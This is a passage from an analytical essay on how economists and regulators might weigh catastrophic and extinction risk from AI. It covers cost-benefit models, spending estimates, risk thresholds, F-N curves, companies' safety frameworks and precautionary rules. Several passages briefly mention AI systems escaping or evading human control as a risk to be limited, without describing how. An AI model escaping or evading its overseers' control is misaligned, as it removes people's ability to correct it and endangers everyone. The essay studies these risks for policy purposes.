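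Eight billion lives are worth $80,000 trillion at an illustrative $10 million each. A 0.1% risk of losing them all then has an expected cost of $80 trillion, which is the value of the eight million expected deaths that Gowers calculated. A 25% risk has an expected cost of $20,000 trillion, which is more than a century of world output at somewhat over $100 trillion a year.

Putting a price on the lives does not settle the dispute over the probability, because the expected loss is proportional to the probability. The sceptics' estimate of 0.12% in the 2023 forecasting study gives an expected loss of $96 trillion, and the concerned group's 20% gives $16,000 trillion, about 167 times as much.

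Few people could pay the larger totals, either. Someone who would give $1,000 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 risk would, at the same rate, give $100,000 to avoid a 1% risk and $2.5 million to avoid a 25% risk. In the United States, $100,000 is more than a year's output per person, and few people could ever raise $2.5 million. Most people outside rich countries could not pay even $1,000. The rate holds for small risks because small payments barely change the rest of a person's life.

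In another way, the price may be too low. When one person dies, others are left to bring up the children and carry on the work. People deciding what to pay for an airbag take this for granted, so their answers leave out what would be lost if nobody survived. Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, wrote that the analysis needs "something more like the value of statistical civilization". He thought that value could be estimated to within about a factor of ten at best.

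### The dismal theorem

Weitzman, a Harvard economist, used climate change as his main case, but his argument applies to any danger with no known limit on the damage. He starts from the fact that losing a dollar hurts more when you have less money. Economists often represent this by scoring well-being as −1/c, where c is consumption as a fraction of today's. Falling to a tenth of today's consumption then lowers the score by 9 points, falling to a hundredth lowers it by 99, and falling to a thousandth lowers it by 999.

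Suppose the chances of these three disasters are 1%, 0.1% and 0.01%, and the pattern continues. Each disaster is about ten times as bad as the one before and a tenth as likely, so each adds about 0.1 points to the expected loss. The total grows without limit as we include worse disasters. If each were instead a hundredth as likely as the one before, the total would settle at about 0.1 points, and an analyst could ignore the remote ones.

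A distribution has a fat tail if extreme outcomes become rare only slowly. Weitzman argued that ignorance about a distribution gives our forecasts a fat tail even when the distribution itself doesn't have one. Suppose outcomes follow a bell curve, in which extremes are very rare, but we have to estimate its width from limited observations. The true width might be much larger than our estimate, and allowing for this raises the probability we assign to extremes. We learn mostly about ordinary outcomes from more observations, because extreme ones hardly ever occur.

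Weitzman kept the sums finite by setting a minimum level of consumption, which he tied to the value society places on its own survival. His "dismal theorem" is that, for any finite amount of data, the amount society should pay now for one more guaranteed unit of future consumption rises without limit as the value placed on survival rises.

He didn't conclude that society should spend an infinite amount. Anyone can remove the infinity by capping the loss or cutting off the tail of the distribution, but the answer then depends on where they set the limit. In his example, there is a 0.5% chance of a catastrophe that ends all life. If survival is worth 1,000 times a year's consumption per person, society should give up 83% of its consumption to avoid that risk. The same formula gives 33% if survival is worth 100 times a year's consumption, which is close to ordinary estimates for a single life,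 and 98% if it is worth 10,000 times.

William Nordhaus, who built some of the best-known economic models of climate change, thought the theorem needed very strong assumptions. In *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010), he showed that a fat tail makes the expected loss unbounded only if well-being falls without limit as consumption approaches zero and the probability of disaster shrinks too slowly to offset that fall.

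He found the assumption about well-being unrealistic. It implies that the world should spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if the chance of a collision has a million zeros after the decimal point. Societies don't behave like this. He suggested treating the loss of everything as extremely bad but not infinitely bad.

Nordhaus checked how fat the tail is by looking at output per person in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. It fell by at least 15% in about 11% of ten-year periods, and by more than half in about 1%. Falls became rarer fairly quickly as their size increased. He calculated that, with a tail of roughly this shape, the theorem would apply only if people were about twice as averse to risk as economists usually assume.

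This is reasonable evidence about wars and slumps, but it has little bearing on AI. Every country in the data had neighbours that could trade with it or send aid, and none of the disasters could have killed everyone.

Nordhaus also pointed out that the theorem does not include policies. If we cannot prevent the worst asteroid strikes, they should not affect what we spend, however terrible they are. A government therefore needs to know how much a measure would reduce the risk.

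Nordhaus seems to be right that the loss is not infinite, at least for extinction. Extinction kills people rather than making them poorer without limit, so the loss is finite if each life has a finite value. But Weitzman's worry about the cap on losses still applies, because the cap is now the total value of everyone's lives, and we have just seen that the answer can change a lot with that value.

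Weitzman thought his theorem mattered most where neither data nor theory puts an upper limit on the possible damage. In 2009 he listed "runaway computer systems" among half a dozen other possible catastrophes, but thought climate change was more critical than any of them. By his test, AI now looks more like climate change than like asteroid strikes, whose frequency astronomers can estimate.

### More than one catastrophe

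Other potential catastrophes compete with AI risk for funding. In *Averting Catastrophes*, Martin and Pindyck (2015) show that it can be a mistake to prevent all of them, even if preventing each one would pass a cost-benefit test when considered alone.

In the simplest example, two catastrophes are certain to happen later, and each will halve consumption. Society can prevent either one by giving up part of its consumption, now and later. If there were only one catastrophe, it would be worth giving up to 33% to prevent it. The second catastrophe makes people poorer in the future, when each remaining dollar will matter more, so it becomes worth giving up to 40% to prevent the first. But preventing both is worth only 60%, not 80%, because people who have already given up 40% find any further sacrifice much more painful.

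Now suppose preventing each one costs 35% of consumption. Each passes the test, since 40% is more than 35%. On Martin and Pindyck's scale of well-being, where higher is better, preventing neither scores −5, preventing both scores −4.73 and preventing just one scores −4.62. Society should therefore prevent only one.

They also applied this to seven real dangers, not including AI, using numbers they stress are rough. If society is moderately averse to risk, it should prevent five of them, but not earthquakes or a climate catastrophe. If it is more averse, it should prevent the climate catastrophe, but not earthquakes, storms or bioterrorism.

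Preventing one catastrophe is worth more if a second threatens to make people poorer, but less if the second threatens to kill everyone, because people saved from AI might die in a pandemic anyway. This effect is small unless the other dangers are large. The problem of competing sacrifices also disappears when preventive measures are cheap compared with the whole economy, and ordinary cost-benefit analysis then works.

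### What should governments spend?

Shulman and Thornley consider measures that are cheap in this sense. They define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least five billion people. They estimate the chance of one at about 1.85% per decade, based on published guesses about AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war. At that rate, the average American has about a 1% chance per decade of dying in one.

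They propose a package of precautions costing less than $400 billion over ten years. They expect it to reduce the chance of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points, which would save about 181,500 American lives on average. At $7 million each, the bottom of the official range, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. If the benefit arrives after ten years and is discounted by 7% a year, it is still worth $646 billion today. About 80% of that goes to Americans who are already alive. With their best guess of a 0.5-point reduction, a value of $11.8 million per life and a 3% discount rate, the benefits are more than 20 times the costs.

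The 0.1-point figure is a judgment, and Shulman and Thornley's only argument for it is that it seems a low bar. If the true figure were 0.05 points, the package would fail their cautious version of the test. We can also learn little about AI from the result for the whole package, because more than 90% of the itemised cost is for pandemics and at most $10 billion is for research on AI safety and governance.

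But we can apply the same method to the $10 billion alone. On the cautious assumptions, the research pays for itself if it reduces the chance of a global catastrophe by about 1.5 in 100,000. If we spread the 2023 sceptics' 0.12% evenly over the years to 2100, the risk is about 16 in 100,000 per decade, and the research would need to remove only about a tenth of that. For spending on this scale, the dispute over the probability may hardly matter.

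In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Jones (2025) calculates a far larger budget. Jones assumes that AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone at the end of the next decade, that spending can remove at most half of this risk, and that spending a whole year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. The calculation values a life at $10 million and gives no weight to future generations.

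The optimal spending in the model is then 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, or more than $4 trillion a year for the United States. This would reduce the risk from 1% to 0.67%. The budget is so large because an average American's remaining life is worth about 180 years of consumption. Jones compares this spending with the response to COVID-19, when Americans gave up about 4% of GDP when faced with a 0.3% risk of death, though he admits that 4% was not necessarily the right amount.

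| Change to the assumptions | Best spending, share of GDP per year |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| The risk is 2% | 23.2% |
| The risk is 0.5% | 8.3% |
| The risk is 0.1% | 0% |
| Money can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
| One future generation counts too | 29.5% |

Jones also ran the model ten million times with different assumptions, drawing the risk evenly between 0 and 2%. The average recommendation was to spend 8.1% of GDP, but a third of the runs recommended spending nothing. When he raised the upper limit on the risk to 10%, the average rose to 20.7%. The average therefore depends on the range he chose, and even the wider range excludes the concerned group's 20%.

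The recommendation to spend nothing at a risk of 0.1% seems to conflict with the case for a $10 billion programme because, in Jones's model, the first billion dollars buys hardly more safety than the hundredth. In practice, a government would presumably start with the cheapest and most promising research, so some spending could be worthwhile even at a low risk. But nobody has measured how much safety a billion dollars buys, and Jones's results depend on this as much as on the probability.

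### How much risk is growth worth?

*The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) presents an earlier model for deciding whether to use the technology at all. The model assumes that advanced AI would raise economic growth from 2% to 10% a year, but with a single, immediate chance of killing everyone. Jones uses it to calculate the highest chance worth taking.

| Aversion to risk | 10% growth | Unlimited consumption at once | 10% growth and half the death rate |
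|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

The risk-aversion parameter measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. At about 1, people keep benefiting substantially as they get richer, so they would accept a one in three chance of extinction in exchange for fast growth. At 2 or 3, which many economists consider more realistic, wealth can improve a life only up to a limit. People would then accept only a few per cent risk of extinction, even for unlimited consumption, because those who are already well off value a longer life more than extra consumption.

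If AI also led to medical progress that cut the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%, the acceptable risk would rise to more than a quarter at either level of risk aversion. This is because a person cares about their total chance of dying, so a lower risk of cancer can offset a higher risk from AI. But halving the death rate is a very strong assumption, since it doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200.

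Giving more weight to the future can either lower or raise the acceptable extinction risk in Jones's model. Without medical progress, the acceptable risk falls because extinction destroys more. With medical progress, Jones found a case in which it rises above 90%, because so many later generations would also live longer. Many people would take this result as a reason to doubt the model. In the model, a 10% chance that everyone dies is no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, and Jones acknowledges that many people disagree.

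*Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) objects that Jones models a misaligned superintelligence as harmful to people without considering what incentives it would have. This is a fair complaint about the source of the risk, but it doesn't change the method of calculation, because someone who thinks such a system would have reasons to leave us alone can enter a lower probability of extinction.

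### Tiny probabilities and forgone cures

One objection to all these calculations is that a tiny probability of a vast loss can outweigh every other consideration. If we count only the eight billion people alive today, removing a one in a trillion chance of extinction is worth $80,000. If we add a hundred trillion future people and value each life the same, it is worth about $1 billion. Anybody who imagines a large enough disaster could then demand a budget to prevent it, and nobody could check whether its probability was one in a trillion or a thousand times lower.

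An analyst could ignore every probability below some cutoff, but Weitzman called such cutoffs arbitrary. Shulman and Thornley avoid the problem by leaving future generations out of the official calculation. They sympathize with the view that humanity's survival matters enormously, but they think a government that acted on it would have to impose sacrifices that voters would reject. They also think ordinary cost-benefit analysis, if governments really followed it, would reduce the risk of extinction by almost as much as acting on that view would.

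This objection is a good argument against paying for protection from one-in-a-trillion risks. It is much weaker against a risk of 0.1%, about an American's chance of dying in a road accident over ten years. A government that regulates cars can't dismiss such a risk as too small to consider, though it can still question where the estimate came from.

The opposite objection is that a government that refuses to do the calculation may overlook the harm that caution can cause. Shulman and Thornley accept that very strict regulation of new technology could deprive people of cures for diseases. The patients those cures would have saved are as hard to identify as the people saved by a safer junction, and accident reports would not record their deaths.

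Jones's assumptions allow a rough estimate of how many deaths a delay would cause. If AI would cut the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%, each year of delay would lead to about 40 million more deaths worldwide. A one-year delay therefore saves lives overall only if it reduces the chance of extinction by more than half a percentage point. Someone who expects a year of safety research to cut the risk from 10% to 9% should support the delay, but someone who puts the whole risk at 0.12% should oppose it, because even eliminating that risk would prevent fewer deaths than the delay would cause. Jones's models don't include this choice, but he notes that it may be best to wait while the risk can still be reduced. Counting years of life instead of deaths would make delay look better, since most people who die each year are old, whereas extinction would also kill the young.

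## How much risk of catastrophe should a society tolerate?

Even if a government knew the probability of an AI catastrophe, it would still have to decide how high a probability to accept. Jones's models derive an answer from how much people value growth and survival. Regulators of aircraft, reactors and chemical plants have mostly used a simpler tool, the risk threshold. An activity may not go ahead if the probability of a stated harm is above the threshold. Ideally, a threshold reflects society's risk tolerance, the amount of risk to the public that a society agrees to accept through a legitimate process.

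### Starr's question

In 1969 Chauncey Starr, an American engineer who had worked on nuclear power, asked how safe is safe enough. He assumed that people's behaviour reveals which risks they accept, so he looked for the answer in accident statistics. According to *Revealed Preferences* (Otway and Cohen, 1975), he found that people seemed to accept voluntary risks about 1,000 times greater than involuntary ones. The acceptable risk also seemed to rise with the cube of the benefit, so an activity that was twice as useful could be eight times as dangerous and still be acceptable. Starr thought that people judged other risks against the death rate from disease.

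Otway and Cohen refitted Starr's data and found that it did not support the relationships he had reported. His curve for involuntary risks had only four points, and he had no measure of benefit for one of them, natural hazards. The other three fitted a curve in which risk rises with the sixth power of benefit better than one in which it rises with the cube, which would mean that doubling the benefit justifies 64 times the risk. Starr had valued electricity at about $1,000 per American, while another plausible method gives about $100. Accident statistics also can't show whether people knew about a risk when they took it, or could have avoided it.

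Regulators kept Starr's distinction between chosen and imposed risks, but not his factor of 1,000. The distinction matters for AI because nearly everyone an AI catastrophe might kill has had no say in whether to run the risk.

### Limits for aircraft, reactors and factories

In American aviation, a failure that would prevent an aircraft from continuing to fly and land safely must have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight hour, according to *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024). *Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) reports that American designers of nuclear power plants must show that they expect core damage less than once in 10,000 reactor-years. *Upper Bounds on Tolerable Risk*, a forum post that collects such limits, lists the same figure for Japan and a limit ten times stricter for Canada, Finland, France and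 Russia.

These limits apply to calculated risk, which can differ from actual risk. The world's large reactors have melted down about once per 4,000 reactor-years, which is more often than even the looser limit allows, though that record includes designs American regulators would never have approved.

Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) sorts risks into three bands. *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) treats a risk that an industry imposes on the public as unacceptable if it gives anybody more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of death a year. For workers, the limit is 1 in 1,000. HSE calls a risk below one in a million a year broadly acceptable and usually requires no further reduction. People may have to tolerate a risk between the unacceptable and broadly acceptable levels, but only if the operator has made it as low as reasonably practicable, a rule known as ALARP.

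The upper limits rarely matter in practice. British construction workers, for example, had about a 1 in 21,000 chance of dying at work in 1999–2000, far below the limit for workers. Most of the pressure to improve therefore comes from the requirement to keep risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). The operator has to ask what more it could do and why it hasn't done it, and must adopt any reasonable measure unless the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

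For example, a chemical plant might expose each of 1,000 neighbours to a 5 in 100,000 yearly risk of death. A new valve would reduce that risk to 4 in 100,000, saving an average of 0.01 lives a year. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, now-withdrawn guidance for major chemical sites, valued a life at about £1.65 million, so the benefit is worth about £16,500 a year. Within the tolerable band, the operator should be willing to spend at least that much. Close to the upper limit, it might have to spend up to ten times as much.

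That calculation requires an estimate of the risk, but other parts of the British system don't. HSE expects operators to follow good practice whatever their risk estimates are. It can also treat an activity as unacceptable because nobody can find a control measure they are confident would work. Britain banned 2-naphthylamine, a potent carcinogen, largely because it was so hard to keep workers from being exposed. A regulator could apply the same test to an AI system that nobody knows how to control, without first estimating its p(doom). Requiring good practice would be harder, because AI developers haven't had long to learn what it is.

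### Many deaths at once

The limit of 1 in 10,000 applies to individual risk, the chance that a particular person will die. A plant can meet this limit whether it exposes 20 people to that risk or 20,000. Regulators therefore also limit societal risk, the chance of an accident that kills many people at once. They often show it on an F-N curve, a graph of the yearly frequency F of accidents that kill N or more people.

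HSE proposed that an accident killing 50 or more people at a single industrial site is intolerable if it is likely to happen more than once in 5,000 years. The figure came from a political judgment about the chemical and fuel installations at Canvey Island, on the Thames. Parliament discussed reports on the installations, and ministers decided that the risk was just tolerable after improvements.

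A single point doesn't give a limit for larger accidents, so an analyst has to draw a line through it. If the line has a slope of −1 on a logarithmic graph, an accident that kills ten times as many people is allowed to happen a tenth as often. HSE used this slope in its guidance for chemical sites. With a slope of −2, the larger accident is allowed to happen a hundredth as often. Dutch nuclear regulators use the steeper slope because they are especially averse to large accidents.

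Countries disagree about how much risk to tolerate, even for accidents that engineers understand fairly well. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable frequency of an accident killing 1,000 people ranged from one in a million to one in 100 billion a year.

### From 50 deaths to eight billion

Extinction would kill 160 million times as many people as the accident in HSE's criterion. With a slope of −1, the highest tolerable frequency is therefore 1/5,000 divided by 160 million, or 1.25 in a trillion a year. With a slope of −2, we divide by 160 million again and get about 8 in a sextillion (10²¹). The individual limit allows a much higher frequency, 1 in 10,000 a year, because if everybody dies, each person's chance of dying is the chance of extinction.

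| Rule | Highest tolerable chance of extinction per year | Years of safe experience needed to support it |
|---|---|---|
| Individual limit | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 |
| F-N line, slope −1 | 1.25 in a trillion | 2.4 trillion |
| F-N line, slope −2 | 8 in a sextillion | About 4 × 10²⁰ |

The individual limit is so much looser because it doesn't depend on how many people share the risk. At 1 in 10,000 a year, the expected toll is 800,000 deaths a year, and humanity would have about a 1% chance of dying out within a century. Along the line with a slope of −1, the number of deaths times their frequency is constant. That product is 0.01 deaths a year for the industrial site, so the same limit applies to one chemical works and to all of humanity. The steeper line gives each death more weight when more people die in the same event.

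The allowance for a single site is arguably too small for a technology that could benefit everyone. Giving AI the combined allowance of 10,000 chemical sites would raise the limit on the shallower line to about 1 in 80 million a year, which is still 8,000 times stricter than the individual limit. HSE warned that its criterion applied directly only to major industrial installations and might not suit even a burst dam or a crush in a stadium. The extrapolation is therefore a poor way to choose a limit for AI, but it shows how much the limit depends on whether a regulator considers the risk to each person or to everyone together.

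Nobody could verify that an AI system met either of the lower limits. By the rule of three, supporting a limit of 1.25 in a trillion would take more than 170 times the age of the universe without an extinction. A theoretical argument would not be enough either. Even if it had only a one in a million chance of being flawed, the chance of extinction if it was flawed would also have to be about one in a million. An argument could more plausibly support the individual limit. It could have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, as long as the chance of extinction if it was flawed was less than 1 in 10.

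The choice of limit also affects whether people need to agree on the probability of catastrophe. The 2023 sceptics put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 0.12%, and the concerned group put it at 20%. Spread evenly over the years, these are about 16 in a million and 3 in 1,000 a year. If we treat both as estimates of extinction, the concerned group's is 29 times the individual limit, while the sceptics' is well below it. But both exceed the limit on the shallower F-N line, the sceptics' by a factor of more than ten million.

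It is also inside Britain's tolerable band, where ALARP applies. A measure that removed a tenth of the risk would save about 12,500 lives a year on average, worth about £20 billion at HSE's price per life. Under the British rule, AI developers would together have to spend at least that much on such a measure every year, even if the sceptics are right. The estimate is only a judgment, but it does not support the view that a risk this small needs no further precautions.

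### Risk thresholds and capability thresholds

AI companies mostly use capability thresholds rather than limits on probability. A capability threshold is a level of ability in an AI model that triggers safeguards or a halt. For example, a company might require stronger security once its model can guide a novice through making a biological weapon. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry's own association, defends this choice in *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), arguing that abilities are easier to measure than risk. Aviation regulators have accident data and understand how aircraft fail, but nobody has comparable knowledge of frontier AI.

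Koessler and colleagues agree that risk estimates for AI are not yet reliable enough to decide whether a company may release a model. But they think companies and regulators should set risk thresholds, because a capability threshold is only a proxy for risk, which also depends on how many people want to misuse the model and how well others can defend themselves. A capability threshold could be too strict if few people want to attack, or too loose if many do. If regulators state a risk threshold in deaths or money, they can apply the same standard to cyberattacks and biological weapons. Otherwise a company may spend heavily on one danger and neglect a larger one.

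Another argument for a risk threshold is that it makes a company commit in advance. A company with a finished model has strong reasons to decide that whatever risk it has found is acceptable. But Koessler and colleagues admit that, with a threshold, the company may be tempted to bias the risk estimate instead. If the limit is 1 in 10,000, analysts whose employer wants to release the model will feel pressure to find 1 in 20,000. NASA's managers settled on 1 in 100,000 for the shuttle even without a formal limit to meet. Koessler and colleagues suggest using outside assessors, or asking different people about each step so that no one person can control the total.

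Their main proposal is to use risk thresholds to set capability thresholds. Suppose a regulator decides that a new model may add no more than 1 in 1,000 to the yearly chance of a biological attack that kills over 1,000 people. If analysts expect ten groups a year to try using the model for such an attack, the model may raise each group's chance of success by no more than 1 in 10,000. Experts then judge what test score corresponds to that increase, and this score becomes the capability threshold. If a safeguard would reliably stop nine of the ten groups, the model could raise the remaining group's chance by up to 1 in 1,000.

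The numbers in this calculation are as uncertain as those in any other risk model, and converting a test score into a probability is still the weakest step. But analysts can do the work before a product is waiting for release, and outsiders can dispute the assumption of ten groups. For now, Koessler and colleagues want the result to inform the company's decisions but not determine them. That seems sensible while the estimates are poor, but it also lets a company overrule an inconvenient result.

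A threshold also needs a clear scope. Wasil and colleagues suggest, only as an illustration, a limit of 1 in 100,000 for AI systems escaping human control. If that limit applied to each release, 100 releases could bring the total to 1 in 1,000. American regulators once set separate limits of 30 in a million each for debris, toxic gas and blast from rocket launches. They later replaced these with a combined limit of 1 in 10,000, about the sum of the three. An AI regulator would similarly have to decide which harms to add together, over what period and across how many companies.

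### What companies and laws require

By late 2025, twelve AI companies had published safety frameworks describing how they would manage catastrophic risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored them on 65 criteria adapted from other dangerous industries. Anthropic came first with 34%, Cohere last with 8%, and the median was 18%. No company reached 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Meta scored 22%, OpenAI 16% and xAI 13%.

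No company specified both a severity of harm and the probability of it that the company would accept. OpenAI counted harm as severe if it killed or gravely injured thousands of people, or cost the economy hundreds of billions of dollars, but didn't say what chance of such harm it would accept. xAI specified a severity of more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage for certain kinds of misuse, but set no tolerance for loss of control. Google DeepMind called its thresholds for misaligned models exploratory and explicitly declined to attach acceptance criteria to them.

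Stelling and colleagues scored what the companies had written, which may differ from what the companies do. Their employer, SaferAI, helped develop the standard they used. A company could reasonably argue that giving a precise probability would be false precision, but that wouldn't explain why companies scored close to zero on seeking outside advice about how much risk to accept.

New laws give these documents more force but don't set the missing number. Companies can sign the EU's Code of Practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. Ziosi and colleagues report that the Code calls for criteria for when a risk is acceptable, including a safety margin. The margin should allow for a model that improves after testing, tests that don't reveal all its abilities, and safeguards that people get round. But each company chooses its own criteria and can express its risk estimate in words such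 as "moderate".

California's SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model helps with weapons of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades its developer's or user's control. HSE's criterion also uses the number 50, but it includes a frequency, once in 5,000 years, and SB 53 does not. Large developers must publish a framework and, as Stelling and colleagues note, can be fined up to $1 million for violating it. This could encourage vague frameworks, since a company that promises less is less likely to violate its framework.

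### Marginal risk

Several companies judge a model by its marginal risk, the risk it adds to some baseline. This makes sense for dangers that already exist. Criminals would attack computer networks even without AI, so a developer shouldn't be held responsible for every attack. Koessler and colleagues recommend measuring the increase in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks means far more deaths than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

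Whether a risk seems tolerable depends heavily on the baseline it is compared with. Ziosi and colleagues found that companies compared a new model with human performance, an earlier state of the world, their own previous model or a competitor's model. Stelling and colleagues found clauses in both OpenAI's and Anthropic's frameworks allowing them to consider competitors' safeguards. Anthropic wrote that if another developer reached dangerous capabilities without equivalent safeguards, it would add little to the risk by comparison and might lower its own requirements.

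If each release is allowed to add 0.1 percentage points to the yearly risk, compared with the latest rival model, 20 releases can add two points even though each one passes. Critics call this likely result a "boiling frog" problem. Koessler and colleagues add that if companies include their competitors' future models in the baseline, each may behave recklessly because it expects the others to. European transport regulators also compare new systems with existing ones, but they require each new one to be at least as safe as the best already in use, which prevents the baseline from getting worse.

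The companies' reasoning is strongest for misuse, because one company's restraint may protect few people if criminals can already get the same help elsewhere. Their reasoning is much weaker for loss of control, because a second AI system that might escape adds danger even if a rival's system might escape too. For loss of control, regulators need to limit the total risk from all AI systems.

### Who should set the limit?

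In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute object to AI companies setting their own limits on risk. They accuse the companies of borrowing engineering terms such as "safety case" and "red-teaming" without keeping their meaning. A safety engineer shows that a system meets a limit that society has accepted. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that without such a limit, a company can call almost anything safe. They are especially worried about military AI, where developers can say that a race with China justifies taking more risk.

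Khlaaf and Myers West draw on Starr, who thought that in a democracy engineers should measure the risk and institutions that represent the public should decide how much to accept. Companies were doing both jobs in the frameworks that Stelling and colleagues scored, which supports Khlaaf and Myers West's complaint. But they make the history sound more democratic than it often was. Koessler and colleagues found that most regulators seem to have copied their limits from other industries or countries, and few had systematically compared costs and benefits.

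Khlaaf and Myers West also blame talk of "existential" risk for loosening standards. On its own, taking extinction seriously should tighten them, as the F-N lines suggest. But it can loosen them when a developer adds that a less careful rival will otherwise build the technology first, because almost any risk then looks smaller than the alternative.

Koessler and colleagues want regulators to set the limits eventually, because regulators have more legitimacy than companies and less to gain from a loose limit. The Federal Aviation Administration decides how often catastrophic aircraft failures may happen, and manufacturers have to comply. Wasil and colleagues propose a similar arrangement for AI, in which the government would set the limits and developers would have to prove that they meet them.

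Experts seem to want a broad group to decide how much risk to tolerate. For *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025), Schuett, Choi and colleagues invited 379 specialists in 2024, and 166 took part. Respondents generally agreed that neither companies nor governments should set thresholds alone, and that outsiders should be able to check whether a model has crossed one, but they disagreed on how to justify a particular threshold. The survey had no direct question about whether thresholds were a good idea, so it may overstate support for them. An open consultation ran alongside it, but its respondents were self-selected, so it can't show what risk the general public would accept.

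Opinion polls have mostly asked about safety without naming a probability. In a 2025 poll for the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, nearly two-thirds of American adults said that nobody should build superhuman AI until it was proven safe and controllable, or ever. This is good evidence that people want a strict limit, but "proven safe" could mean a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe or a one-in-a-billion chance. Asking people for a number might not help much, because their estimates of extinction risk changed greatly when the Forecasting Research Institute changed the format and examples in its questions.

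HSE published its reasoning about nuclear power because it believed the public should have an accurate account of the risks. It disagreed with some British experts who had thought that ordinary people couldn't follow risk figures and were better off without them. Max Tegmark, the physicist who found the gap in the collider argument, has similarly urged AI companies to calculate and publish the probability that people will lose control of superintelligent AI. He calls this probability the Compton constant, after Arthur Compton's supposed limit of three in a million for the first atomic test. Tegmark estimates that it is above 90% if companies race to build such systems.

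Publishing the estimates would at least reveal a company that expected to exceed any limit a regulator might plausibly choose. It would help less with estimates nearer the limit, because a company that reported 1 in 20,000 might be wrong by a factor of 1,000. A published estimate also wouldn't settle who may accept the risk. British ministers could decide about Canvey Island because they answered to a parliament that represented the people living there. A limit on extinction risk set in Washington or Brussels would also determine how much risk is allowed for billions of people who can't vote in either place.

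## When does precaution justify restraint without a probability?

A limit on the chance of extinction is no use to a regulator who can't tell whether an AI system exceeds it. Supporters of precaution think a government can sometimes justify restraint anyway. In its best-known form, the precautionary principle is the rule that a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to postpone measures against serious or irreversible harm. Treaties contain several versions of the principle, and philosophers have asked whether any of them can work as a rule for choosing between policies, such as pausing the development of advanced AI or proceeding with it.

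### What a precautionary rule contains

The philosopher Neil Manson argued that every version of the precautionary principle has the same three parts, as Turner and Hartzell (2004) explain in *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle*. The damage condition describes the harm an activity might cause. The knowledge condition sets how much evidence must link the activity to the harm. The remedy is what people should do if both conditions hold.

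| Version | Damage condition | Knowledge condition | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rio Declaration, 1992 | Serious or irreversible damage | Full scientific certainty is lacking | Don't use the uncertainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures |
| Wingspread statement, 1998 | Any harm to health or the environment | Some causes and effects are not fully established | Take precautionary measures |
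| Manson's "catastrophe principle" | Catastrophe | The catastrophe is merely possible | Take the proposed precaution |

The Rio version of the precautionary principle is weak. Turner and Hartzell point out that people can comply with it while taking no precautions, as long as their excuse isn't scientific uncertainty. The Wingspread statement is stronger because it calls for action. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, it also puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity. But the statement doesn't specify who must act or how much they must do. For AI, a precaution could mean not building a system, making its escape less likely, limiting the damage it could do, or preparing to repair that damage afterwards, though preparing for repair wouldn't help against extinction.

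### The least bad worst case

Maximin is the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner illustrates it with two options. With the first, you either receive $100 or get shot. With the second, you either receive $50 or get a slap on the wrist. Someone who follows maximin takes the second option without asking how likely the shooting is.

Here are some invented payoffs for AI:

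| Policy | Advanced AI is controllable | Advanced AI is uncontrollable |
|---|---|---|
| Proceed | 100 | −1,000 |
| Pause, and everyone else pauses too | 40 | 40 |
| Pause, but a less careful rival proceeds | 40 | −1,100 |

If everyone would join the pause, a government's options are the first two rows. Its worst outcome is −1,000 if it proceeds and 40 if it pauses, so a government that follows maximin will pause.

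Maximin is a poor rule when the worst case is bearable. In *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, the legal scholar Sunstein (2024) imagines a technology that, compared with a ban, would bring $2 billion a year in net benefits at best and lose $10 million a year at worst. Under maximin, a government would have to ban it.

Gardiner therefore limits maximin to cases that meet four conditions, which he adapted from the philosopher John Rawls: reliable probabilities are unavailable, the decision-makers care little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees, the rejected options have unacceptable outcomes, and all the outcomes considered are realistic.

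For AI, the condition about gains is probably the hardest to meet. Sunstein warns that eliminating the worst cases would also mean losing extraordinary gains in money, health and safety. Jones's models suggest that people might care little about those gains if AI only makes them richer and extra wealth soon stops improving their lives. The condition would then roughly hold, but it clearly fails if AI also halves the death rate. A two-year pause comes closer to meeting the condition than a permanent ban because it would sacrifice less.

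Sunstein also thinks complete ignorance of the probabilities is rare, because officials can often at least give a range. When they can't, he suggests they ask how much worse the worst case is than the other bad outcomes, and what they would lose by avoiding it.

Sunstein (2006), in *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle*, defended a precautionary principle limited to catastrophes, based partly on the distinction between risk and uncertainty. His other two reasons were that people sometimes fail to appreciate the expected value of truly catastrophic losses, and that politicians may delay action when the costs come now and the benefits much later. Those two reasons apply even when the probability is known. Buchak (2023), in *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments*, likewise argues that the best foundation for precaution is giving extra weight to bad outcomes, whether or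 not their probabilities are known.

### Repeated chances of ruin

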